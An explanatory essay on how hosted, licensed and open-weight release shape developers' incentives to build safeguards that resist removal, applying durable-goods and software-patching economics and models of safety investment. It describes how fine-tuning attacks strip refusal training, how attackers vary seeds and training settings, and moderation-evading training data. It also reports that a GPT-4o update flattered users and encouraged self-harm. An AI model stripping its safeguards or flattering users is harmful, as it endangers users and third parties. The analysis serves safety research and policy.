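# How the way an AI model is offered affects its developer's incentive to build lasting safeguards

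## Ways of offering a model, and who can remove its safeguards

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on machines it controls and sell access to it, or it can give others a copy. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and keeps the underlying files private. The Chinese company DeepSeek put its R1 model on the internet for anyone to download. Developers build in safeguards to stop their models from giving harmful help, but anyone with a copy of a model can try to remove them by altering it. How a developer offers a model may also affect how much effort it puts into safeguards that resist removal, because it affects the developer's sources of income and how much of any harm the developer pays for.

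### Weights, training and refusals

A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units are connected, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone with the file of weights and a large enough computer can run the model and change it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two downloadable models fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller runs in just 16 gigabytes of memory.

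Developers set a model's weights mainly through pretraining. They feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 governments and international organisations advised on, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

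Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it costs far less than pretraining. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology images. Developers use the same technique for refusal training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and then reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This changes how the model responds, but much of what it learned in pretraining stays in the weights. Someone can undo the refusals with a fine-tuning attack, which trains the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

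### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Refusal training, data filtering and "unlearning" all affect the model's weights, so any copy of the weights file includes these safeguards. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it. Unlearning tries to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has acquired it.

System-level safeguards operate outside the model. A filter may check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, while staff and software watch for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against misuse, though the filters require extra computing and some attacks get past them. They list watermarks and similar tracing tools separately because those tools help investigators track where a model or its output has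 gone but do not block anything.

Publishing the weights removes most of this outer layer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that external filters can be valuable companions to a published model, but that users who hold the model can trivially disable them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about controls on who gets access. OpenAI called its document on the two models a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other companies would build the systems around them, and some would need to recreate protections that OpenAI runs for its own customers.

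### Five forms of access

With metered hosted access, the customer sends requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud partner's machines and pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond Release* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in early 2025. The host can identify users, limit how fast they send requests and block them at any time.

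A subscription gives the customer the same kind of access as metering, but for a flat fee and usually through an app. The safeguards can be identical. Unlike under metering, an extra request adds to the developer's costs without adding revenue.

Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer upload training examples, which the developer uses to train a private version of the model. The customer can use that version but never receives the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* treats changes to the weights as a threat only to open models. That is right for direct editing, but it overlooks hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers change weights they cannot see. The developer can still screen the uploaded data, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that it can also detect an attack and revoke the resulting model. Detection is not certain, however. *TamperBench* (2026),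 a test suite for attacks of this kind, includes training data written to pass moderation and still produce a harmful model.

A developer can also license its weights under contract to a particular customer, such as a bank that wants to run the model in its own data centre, or to a cloud company that resells access. Either way, another firm has the weights, so the developer relies on the contract, and on its ability to check compliance, to keep the safeguards in place. This is true even though the cloud company's customers see what looks like ordinary hosted access. The scale of access levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* runs from fully closed to fully open and has no separate level for such private licences.

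Anyone can obtain open weights. Releasing open weights involves sharing less than "open source" does, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Some also attach conditions on use, but these are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Conditions are easier to enforce against a private licensee, because the developer knows who the licensee is and can sue.

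Many people who use open-weight models never download the weights. Buying the graphics processors to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000 at early-2025 prices, Solaiman and colleagues estimate, so smaller users pay a hosting company per token to run it. The host can add filters and close accounts, much as a closed developer would. But it sets its own policies, and users it turns away can switch to a less strict host or rent servers and run the model themselves.

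| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Which safeguards work | Who can remove them | Can the developer monitor, repair or withdraw the model? | How the developer earns money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered hosted access | Developer or its cloud partner | Those inside the weights and system-level ones | The host; users can only try to get around them | Yes | Fee per token |
| Subscription | Developer or its cloud partner | Those inside the weights and system-level ones | The host; users can only try to get around them | Yes | Flat periodic fee |
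| Hosted fine-tuning | Developer or its cloud partner | Both kinds, plus screening of training data | Customers can weaken those inside the weights; the host controls the rest | Yes, including each private version | Fees for training and for use |
| Weights licensed to a customer or cloud | Developer and licensee | Those inside the weights; system-level ones if the licensee runs them | The licensee, perhaps in breach of contract | As far as the contract allows and the licensee complies | Licence fee or share of sales |
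| Open weights, run by the user | Anyone | Those inside the weights, until a user removes them | Any holder | No; it can only offer a new version | Nothing from the copy; possibly from related products |
| Open weights, hosted by a third party | The host and anyone else | Those inside the weights; system-level ones if the host adds them | The host, or anyone with a separate copy | No, though the host can do so for its own service | Nothing, unless the licence requires payment |

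Publishing weights still has substantial benefits. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights let groups without hundreds of millions of dollars study and adapt a capable model, for instance to serve a minority language. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and more researchers can look for flaws. They estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. They also describe one way to judge a release, which is by its "marginal risk", or how much it adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. However, a series of releases that each add a little risk can add up to a large increase.

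### What durability means

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard durable if removing it by changing the model's weights is impossible or significantly harder. The second, weaker condition is the one that matters in practice because, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Durability is then the amount of data, computing, skill and time that a determined user needs to undo the safeguard.

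This cost has a ceiling, because an attacker could instead train a new model with no safeguards. For that reason, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which proposed a method of training models to withstand fine-tuning attacks, does not consider attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining. For OpenAI's larger open model, the full training run, including pretraining, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. The ceiling may be much lower in practice if someone has already published a model of similar ability with weaker safeguards, since an attacker will use that one instead.

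The same paper gives "fine-tuning for 500 steps" as an example of a reasonable limit on what an attacker can do. In each step, the training program works through a batch of examples and then adjusts the model's weights once. A claim that a safeguard resisted 500 steps leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it.

The number of examples processed in training depends on the batch size as well as the number of steps. Training for 500 steps processes 32,000 examples with a batch size of 64, but only 2,000 with a batch size of four. The quality and type of the examples matter too, and expert laboratory protocols are presumably harder to collect than rude answers. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for data holds attackers back in practice.

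The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much computing an attack needs. The computing per step depends on the size of the model and of the batch, and on whether the attacker adjusts every weight or trains a small add-on. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

An attacker can also vary the attack. Qi and colleagues made two published defences fail merely by repeating the attack with different random seeds, which changed details such as the order of the training examples. An attacker can choose another learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or another training method, or train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer must finalise its defence before release, while the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards. They repeat advice from earlier security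 research that few realistic attackers can run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000, so they measure harmfulness at many points along a long attack instead of at a single stopping point.

Safe ratings, an example Qi and colleagues use, are a better pattern for such claims. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Someone with better tools or more time might still open it. A comparable claim about an AI model might be that a skilled attacker with 10,000 relevant documents and one rented processor for a week could not, by any method of fine-tuning, restore the model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens without ruining its general ability. The claim includes the last condition because Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and remains useful. Researchers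 have not agreed on a unit for measuring how much an attack requires. They variously count tokens, steps, computing and effort, so their results are hard to compare.

The likely attacker also depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Ordinary customers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they fine-tune it for harmless work. A safeguard that survives this fine-tuning may still fail quickly against someone who sets out to break it. Qi and colleagues call the first problem average-case safety and the second worst-case security, and their tests concern the second.

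### Repair after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI had no comparable way to take that release back, and had already acknowledged in the model card that once the weights were out, it could neither add protections nor revoke access.

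According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down after launch. It loses all of these powers over downloaded copies. Sites such as Hugging Face can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to a motivated person who finds another copy. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason not to.

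A host can therefore replace safeguards that fail. It has to notice the failure first and can't undo harm already done, but the next version can close the gap for every user at once. A released model's safeguards have to last for as long as the model is worth misusing, even against attacks that nobody had thought of at release. Hosting gives this advantage only while the weights stay private. A thief who copied them would have much the same freedom as someone who downloaded an open model, so keeping the weights secure is part of the safeguard. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

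Releasing a model's weights thus makes durable safeguards more necessary, but developers who release weights will not necessarily invest more in them. Experiments can show, to some degree, how durable engineers can make a safeguard, but how much a developer gains from that durability depends on its customers, legal exposure and rivals. A company that hosts its model and does not sell fine-tuning might know how to harden refusals against fine-tuning but see little reason to pay for it, because its customers cannot change the weights. A company that publishes its weights has few other defences, but it may lose no sales and pay no damages when someone else removes the safeguards.

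## Economic models of selling, renting and repairing

Economists have long studied whether companies profit from making products that last. Models from the 1970s and 1980s compare a company that sells machines with one that rents them out. Later models compare software that customers run themselves with software that the vendor runs for them. Both comparisons resemble the choice between publishing an AI model's weights and hosting the model, but they differ from it in several ways that matter for safeguards.

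### A seller who cannot promise to keep the price up

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, asked what happens when a single company sells a durable good, meaning one that buyers can use for a long time. His example, which VoxEU retells, was a single owner of all the land in the United States. A monopolist normally restricts supply to keep the price high, so the landowner would sell some plots at a high price and hold back the rest. But once the first buyers have paid, the owner can gain by offering the remaining land more cheaply to people who refused the first price. Buyers who foresee this price cut will wait for it.

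Coase conjectured that if the seller can change the price often enough, the price will fall at once to the level that competing sellers would charge. Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta (2018), in *The Effect of a Finite Time Horizon in the Durable Good Monopoly*, describe the seller as competing with future versions of itself, and call this the commitment problem. A commitment is a choice that a company cannot later reverse, or can reverse only by taking a loss that others can see. Announcing that the price will never fall is not a commitment, because the company would profit from breaking its word.

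### Renting and selling over two periods

*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow, 1982) presents a simple two-period model of the problem, which the lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* work through. Suppose a machine lasts exactly two periods and costs nothing to make, and the company values later income as much as immediate income. The values customers place on using the machine for one period are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share q of customers use it, the user who values it least will pay p = 1 − q per period.

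A company that rents out its machines earns q(1 − q) each period. This is greatest when q is 0.5, so the company charges 0.50 and earns 0.25 per period, or 0.50 over two periods.

A company that sells can earn as much as one that rents if it can commit to selling nothing in the second period. It sells 0.5 machines in the first period. The last buyer values each period's use at 0.50 and so pays 1.00 for both periods, which again brings in 0.50. Without that commitment, the company could earn another 0.0625 in the second period by selling 0.25 more machines at 0.25 each. A machine would then be worth only 0.25 to its existing owners for that period, instead of the 0.50 they had paid. Buyers who expected this would not have paid 1.00 in the first place.

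Working out what a seller without commitment will do starts with the second period. If the company has already sold q₁ machines and now sells q₂ more, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. The company maximises q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂), ignoring the loss to earlier buyers. It therefore sells q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2, and the price is also (1 − q₁)/2.

In the first period, the last person to buy values one period's use at 1 − q₁. Buying immediately leaves this person with 2(1 − q₁) − p₁, the value of two periods' use minus the first price. Waiting leaves them with (1 − q₁)/2, the value of one period's use minus the second price. The company can raise p₁ until the two options are equally good, so p₁ = 1.5(1 − q₁).

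The company's total income is therefore 1.5q₁(1 − q₁) from the first period plus (1 − q₁)²/4 from the second. The derivative of this total with respect to q₁ is 1 − 2.5q₁, so the total peaks at q₁ = 0.4. The company sells 0.4 machines at 0.90 in the first period, which brings in 0.36, and 0.3 machines at 0.30 in the second, which brings in 0.09. It earns 0.45 in all, a tenth less than the renter.

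| Arrangement | First period | Second period | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 0.5 machines at 0.50 | 0.5 machines at 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selling, with a binding promise to sell no more | 0.5 machines at 1.00 | None | 0.50 |
| Selling, with no binding promise | 0.4 machines at 0.90 | 0.3 machines at 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selling machines that last one period | 0.5 machines at 0.50 | 0.5 machines at 0.50 | 0.50 |

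Customers are better off when the company cannot commit. The value they get from the machines, minus what they pay, is 0.325, compared with 0.25 under renting.

Renting solves the company's problem because the company still owns every machine. If it puts more machines on the market in the second period, the rent for every machine falls and the company bears the whole loss. When a company sells its machines instead, its earlier customers bear part of that loss, so they protect themselves by paying less at the start.

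### Why a seller might shorten a product's life

The last row of the table shows another solution. If the machines wear out after one period, none are left over to push down the second-period price, and the company earns as much as it would by renting. The shorter life adds no cost in this example because replacements are free to make.

In a later paper, *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986), Bulow showed that a monopolist may shorten a product's life even when replacements cost money. Earlier economists had argued that rational customers pay less for a product that wears out sooner, so a company gains most by providing any given amount of use as cheaply as possible. Bulow replied that this overlooks the commitment problem. Machines that survive into the second period usually add to the total supply, because the company does not cut its new output by as much, and the extra supply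 lowers the price.

In one of his examples, the price of using a machine for one period is 100 − q, where q is the number of machines in use. Machines cost 20 each to make in the first period, however long they last, and 10 each in the second. A renter makes 45 machines that last for both periods and earns a profit of 4,050. A seller makes 40, designs them so that only half survive, then makes 35 new ones, for a profit of 3,725. The seller spends 200 replacing the 20 that wear out, though it could have made all 40 last at no extra cost. Compared with renting, customers gain about 288 and the company loses 325, a small overall loss.

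Competition can reverse this incentive. A company that expects a rival has a reason to make its products last, or to sell more of them and rent out fewer, because customers who already own machines leave less demand for the rival. When Bulow added a rival in the second period and assumed that all product lifespans cost the same to provide, the established company chose to have half of its machines survive. With two equal competitors from the start, 60% survived, and the share approached 100% as he added more companies. In these examples, companies compete by choosing how much to produce. Bulow noted that if they compete on price instead, a longer-lasting product may lead rivals to charge less, which weakens or reverses the effect.

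Bulow compared the theory with figures from IBM and Xerox, which both faced growing competition. Sales rose from 27% of IBM's revenue in 1970 to 58% in 1983, and from 22% to 46% at Xerox, while rentals fell. He called the figures only loosely consistent with the theory and listed at least five reasons for caution, including changes in tax law that had made leasing less attractive to manufacturers.

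### Other ways to commit, and exceptions to Coase's argument

A seller can try to make its promises believable in other ways. Bulow mentions building a reputation, as a publisher does by always waiting a long time before releasing the paperback. A company can also build a factory too small to flood the market later. *Durable Good Monopoly* adds a money-back guarantee, under which the company compensates earlier buyers for any price cut. According to the notes, such a guarantee is hard to enforce if the company can cut prices secretly or improve the product instead.

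Coase's conjecture also depends on costs. *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn, 1986) showed that a monopolist expands output more slowly if each further unit costs more to make, so the full conjecture holds only when that cost is constant. The conjecture also depends on the number of buyers. Berbeglia and colleagues give an example with four customers, who value a product at 100, 85, 80 and 50. A company restricted to one price does best by charging 80, which earns 240. With two periods, it can sell to the first two customers at 80 and then to the other two at 50, earning 260. The customer who values the product at 85 gains nothing by waiting, because the company would then charge 80 again in the second period. With thousands of customers, one person's decision to wait would not affect the later price.

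Recent work has found further exceptions. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023), the seller can offer contracts that run over several periods and choose each period whether to keep or replace them. Its profit then stays above the level Coase's argument implies. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) finds that a seller with many different goods can recover its power over prices by bundling them, because a buyer's total value for the bundle is easier to predict than the value of each item. But if the seller can revise its offers frequently enough, buyers lose little by waiting and Coase's result returns.

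### Software that the vendor can repair

An owner who rents out machines controls their future supply. Software vendors can often repair a product after customers have begun to use it. A car maker that recalls a faulty model has to pay for work on every car, but a software company can write a patch once and distribute it to a million customers for nearly the same cost as to a thousand.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled how the ability to patch software after release affects its quality at release. A patch costs about the same however many users it reaches, so it is a better investment when there are more users. A vendor therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it once the market has grown. In the model, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a maker of physical goods with similar costs would, but invests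 more in support afterwards. Even so, the monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society as a whole.

Two later models describe how quality changes when the vendor runs the software itself and charges a subscription (software as a service). Choudhary (2007), in *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, compared this with a one-time payment for permanent use, where customers get new features by choosing to pay for upgrades. Choudhary found that under most conditions the subscription vendor invests more in developing its product, and that quality, profit and social welfare are all higher as a result.

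*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) examines defects instead of features. A vendor that runs the software itself bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it on their own machines. In the model, it still releases the software earlier and with more defects, and then patches a smaller proportion of them. It also earns more profit despite its higher defect costs.

The two results are compatible, since a company can spend heavily on new features and still leave more bugs in its product. But they make it risky to argue that hosting improves quality in general. Choudhary's 2007 model supports the idea that recurring income encourages investment in what customers want. Building a safeguard against misuse is more like fixing the defects in *Patching the Cloud*, because both matter mainly when something goes wrong. If that comparison holds, a company that bears more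 of the cost of failures may still release early.

Choudhary and Zhang also found that the hosted vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than would be socially efficient. That finding is a poor guide to AI misuse if most of the harm falls on people outside the market, such as fraud victims who never bought access to a model. Counting their interest in the model's safeguards would raise the amount of repair that is worthwhile for society.

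### How far the comparison with AI holds

Bulow had machines such as copiers and computers in mind, and the later models are about conventional software. Applying any of these models to AI safeguards relies on an analogy that is not tested in the models.

Hosted access is close to renting, since the developer keeps the weights and the customer pays for current use. It also avoids a problem that Bulow saw in car rental, where the owner can't easily tell how much damage a renter has done, because ordinary requests to a hosted model don't change its weights. Hosted access also resembles patchable software, since the developer can replace a filter for all its customers at once.

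Published weights are more like a machine that the company has sold outright. The file does not wear out, and the developer cannot recall it. Unlike a machine, the file can be copied. Coase's landowner has to worry about its own future sales, but a company that sold unprotected weights would also face competition from every customer, since any of them could pass on a perfect copy and keep the original. This gives a developer a strong reason to host, independent of Coase's argument, so the fact that a company hosts its best model does not show that it is solving the commitment problem.

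Private licensing falls between renting and selling. A contract can forbid copying and set an end date, as a lease does, but the licensee still has the file. The developer may also have only a few large customers, each of whom knows that its own decision to wait could change the later price. Coase's argument is weaker in such a market, as Berbeglia and colleagues' four-customer example illustrates.

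Bulow's prediction about short product lives is hard to apply to safeguards. In his model, durability is the share of machines that still work in the second period, and customers whose machines have stopped working need new ones. An AI model whose safeguards have stopped working can still write code and answer questions. Someone who wanted the refusals gone now finds it more useful and has no reason to replace it. A developer therefore can't increase later sales by giving a model weak safeguards, and Bulow's theory gives no reason to suspect that developers are trying to.

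A developer could make a model obsolete by releasing better versions often. Bulow thought the timing of new products was perhaps the main form of planned obsolescence, although his model did not cover it. New versions reduce what customers will pay for the old one but do not take its weights out of circulation, so its safeguards may matter long after it stops earning money.

Coase's theory is also hard to apply to open weights because developers usually give them away. His seller wants to protect a high price, and its customers fear paying too much. When the weights are free, the developer has no price to protect, and nobody who downloads them loses money when a better free model appears. Coase's problem then disappears, and his theory cannot explain why the company published the weights. Explaining that requires models of the release decision that include the company's gains from other products.

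Customers also have less reason to pay for safeguards than for durability. In Bulow's model, people pay more for a machine that lasts longer, so a company that shortens its life must charge less. Many AI customers would pay nothing extra for a safeguard that is hard to remove, because it mostly protects other people and the customer may notice it only when the model refuses a legitimate request. Developers therefore lack part of the usual commercial incentive for quality, whether they host the model or publish it.

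Some customers want robust refusals. A bank that fine-tunes a model to answer its account holders would be embarrassed by abusive replies, so it benefits if the refusals survive harmless fine-tuning. That gives the developer a reason to invest in what Qi and colleagues call average-case safety, but much less reason to invest in worst-case security, since the bank does not plan to attack its own model.

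The method of payment may also have a small effect. A host that charges by the token earns less from a short refusal than from the long answer it replaces, while a host that charges a flat subscription saves some computing by refusing. Subscriptions therefore slightly favour safeguards, unless refusals annoy customers so much that they cancel. Neither effect is likely to matter much for the rare requests that could lead to great harm, because those requests bring in a tiny part of a host's income.

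### Promises about safeguards

Hosting removes Coase's commitment problem over prices, but it leaves one over safeguards. A host could loosen a filter when a competitor gains ground, using the same control that allowed OpenAI to withdraw a faulty version of GPT-4o. The host can promise not to, but outsiders may find it hard to check whether it has kept that promise. The lecture notes' warning about secret price cuts applies more strongly to safeguards, because customers see the price they pay, while a slightly weaker filter may go unnoticed for months.

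Publishing a model's weights is a commitment in the economic sense, because the developer cannot reverse it. Outsiders can test the exact file that users will have, and the developer cannot secretly weaken that file later. But the people who download the weights are not bound by this commitment, and the developer can no longer repair their copies. This is a serious loss for a developer that wants to keep improving its safeguards, but less so for one that would otherwise have been tempted to weaken them.

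A host can use some of the remedies that economists suggest for sellers, such as building a reputation for keeping its word or signing a contract that makes it pay compensation if it lowers its standards. Both give the host something to lose, but they work best when outsiders can see that it has broken its promise, which again depends on how well they can inspect a system that stays on the developer's machines.

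### Repairing later and having one chance

A developer that hosts its model earns recurring income, which gives it a reason to keep investing in safeguards, since a scandal over misuse might drive some customers away. But it can also postpone the work, because it expects to be able to fix failures as they appear. A developer that publishes its model's weights has only one chance to build safeguards into them. That makes work before release more valuable, but the developer may have little revenue to protect.

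Suppose, for example, that strengthening a safeguard before launch costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a serious failure from 50% to 10%. While a failure lasts, misuse of the model causes $1 million of harm a week. A host finds and repairs the failure in four weeks, spends $500,000 on the repair, and bears half of the harm through lost customers and legal claims. A publisher cannot repair the failure, so the misuse continues for 100 weeks, but the publisher bears only 1% of the harm.

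| | Host | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a failure, including any repair | $4.5 million | $100 million |
| Part of that cost borne by the developer | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Average saving to the developer from early work | $1 million | $0.4 million |
| Average saving to society from early work | $1.8 million | $40 million |

Neither company would spend the $2 million voluntarily. For the host, skipping the early work is also the right decision for society, because the work would prevent an average of only $1.8 million in harm and repair costs. The publisher's decision is far more damaging, since the same spending would prevent an average of $40 million in harm. The loss is smaller in the host's case because the host can end the misuse quickly, even though it did no more than the publisher before launch.

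With these figures, the host would do the early work if it expected failures to last more than nine weeks before repair. Its incentive therefore depends on how quickly it notices misuse. A host that monitors its service poorly might also underestimate how long failures last. The publisher would do the work if it bore more than 5% of the harm, so a modest change in liability, or in what its customers demand, could affect a publisher's decision more than a large change would affect a host's.

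The calculation leaves out harms that happen quickly and cannot be undone. If a single answer helped someone start an epidemic, repairing the filter four weeks later would do little good, and the host would have no better reason to wait than the publisher. The argument for postponing repairs is strongest when harm builds up gradually, as it might with spam or small frauds, and when the host can see it.

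A host's incentive to invest in safety also doesn't determine which safeguards it will choose. If filters and account bans stop misuse more cheaply, a host could spend more on safety than a publisher and still produce weights with less durable safeguards. A publisher that invests in safety has to put most of its effort into the weights.

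## Models of who pays for safety when others build on the model

Many people use an AI model through a product that another company has built on it. A travel agency might pay for access to a large model and use it to build a booking chatbot. Either the model's developer or the agency can spend money to make the chatbot safer, and each benefits from what the other spends. Two recent theoretical models describe how the companies divide this work. In both, companies choose how much safety to add, but not how hard it will be to remove, so the results apply to durability only indirectly.

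### Two companies that invest in turn

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a provider that makes a general model and a specialist that adapts it. The government first announces any minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree on how to split future revenue, with a share δ going to the provider. The provider builds the model to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level β₁. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

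In the simplest version, safety is the product's only feature and revenue is proportional to it. The provider's payoff is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)², where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The specialist pays only for the safety it adds. Because costs grow with the square of the investment, each further improvement costs more than the last.

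Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. As with Bulow's machines, the solution starts with the last move. Each extra unit of safety earns the specialist 0.5 and costs it 2x, where x is the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25 however much the provider has added. The provider expects this, makes the same calculation for itself, and also stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

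### How a weak legal minimum can reduce safety

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4 but requires nothing of the provider. This is lower than the 0.5 the product reached without any law, but the provider can now invest nothing. The specialist would prefer to stop at 0.25, but the law makes it continue to 0.4. It still earns 0.04, so it stays in the market.

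The provider gives up 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. At the same time, final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues call this effect backfiring.

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by investing as before. At 0.5 or above, the law guarantees at least as much safety as the companies would have chosen themselves. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range is narrower when the provider's share is small. If the provider received 10% of the revenue, only minimums between 0.475 and 0.5 would backfire.

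The effect remains when the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. With a minimum safety level of 0.49, the split that maximises their combined payoff gives the provider about 88% of the revenue, and safety still ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5. Simulations suggested the same result under three other bargaining rules.

Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. They solved 49,686 cases by computer and again found that a minimum safety requirement can backfire when it is slightly below the unregulated safety level and falls mainly on the specialist. In their examples where the rule applied only to the specialist, the provider invested only in performance and left the specialist to meet the safety requirement. That would be a bad division of work for a safeguard such as data filtering, which only the company that pretrains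 the model can carry out.

### Why a minimum for both companies can help both

Without regulation, the two companies invest less in safety than would be best for them jointly, because each unit of safety raises their combined revenue by 1 but each company receives only half of that. Their combined payoff would be highest if each invested 0.5. Final safety would then be 1, and each would earn 0.25.

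An informal agreement to do this would fail because the specialist, like Coase's seller, would later want to break its promise. Once the provider has invested 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it promised. The specialist would then make 0.3125 and the provider 0.125, which is less than the provider would have made with no agreement. The provider can foresee this, so it invests only 0.25 in the first place.

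A law that requires 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product would solve the problem, because neither company could then cut back. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry. Companies may have other motives, such as wanting rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet.

The table compares four sets of rules when the companies split the revenue equally.

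| Legal minimum | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the finished product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the provider's model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the provider's model and 1 for the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

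### One provider and many competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to several competing firms. When a firm has an accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, it loses money through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider pays nothing for accidents directly, but it has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

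The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider. After that, the firms decide how much safety training to add for their own products, and finally how much to produce.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples. More examples mean fewer accidents, though each one helps less than the one before. The provider's examples help every firm, but they suit each firm's product less well than examples the firm collects itself. In Tsoy's model, n examples from the provider are worth n^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's.

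Each firm keeps adding examples until another would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. This gives the firm a target for the total amount of training. If the provider does more, the firm does that much less, and it adds nothing once the provider alone meets the target.

### How the companies settle the fee

The firm and the provider bargain over the gain from their deal, which is the firm's savings in production costs from using the model, minus the cost of the remaining accidents and of the firm's own safety training. If they fail to agree, the firm works without the model.

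Tsoy uses a standard solution, Nash-in-Nash bargaining. Each firm-provider pair chooses the fee that maximises (the firm's gain)^(1−φ) × (the provider's gain)^φ, where φ is the provider's bargaining power, taking the other firms' deals as given. When φ is 0.5 and the fee is a fixed sum, the two split the gain equally.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because the training saves money for every firm that builds on the model, while the provider collects only part of that saving through fees. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already invested.

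Competition among the firms has the opposite effect, because a firm with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals. Firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, and are willing to pay more for a safer model. In some competitive markets, this could push the provider's investment above the level that is best for the industry.

The provider's incentive to invest in safety also grows with the number of customers, because the same training can bring in higher fees from all of them. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much that the customers add nothing themselves.

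### Subscriptions and fees per token

Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety training when it charges subscriptions than when it charges by the token. A fee per token raises the cost of each sale for the firm building on the model, which then produces less and loses business to rivals. The firm therefore loses more than a dollar for every dollar the provider gains. A fixed fee leaves the firm's production unchanged, so the provider can collect more of the value safety training creates.

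In an invented case for Tsoy's formulas, ten firms sell very similar products (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical). The provider has half the bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5. Each firm wants training worth 150 of its own examples, each of which costs 20 times as much as one of the provider's.

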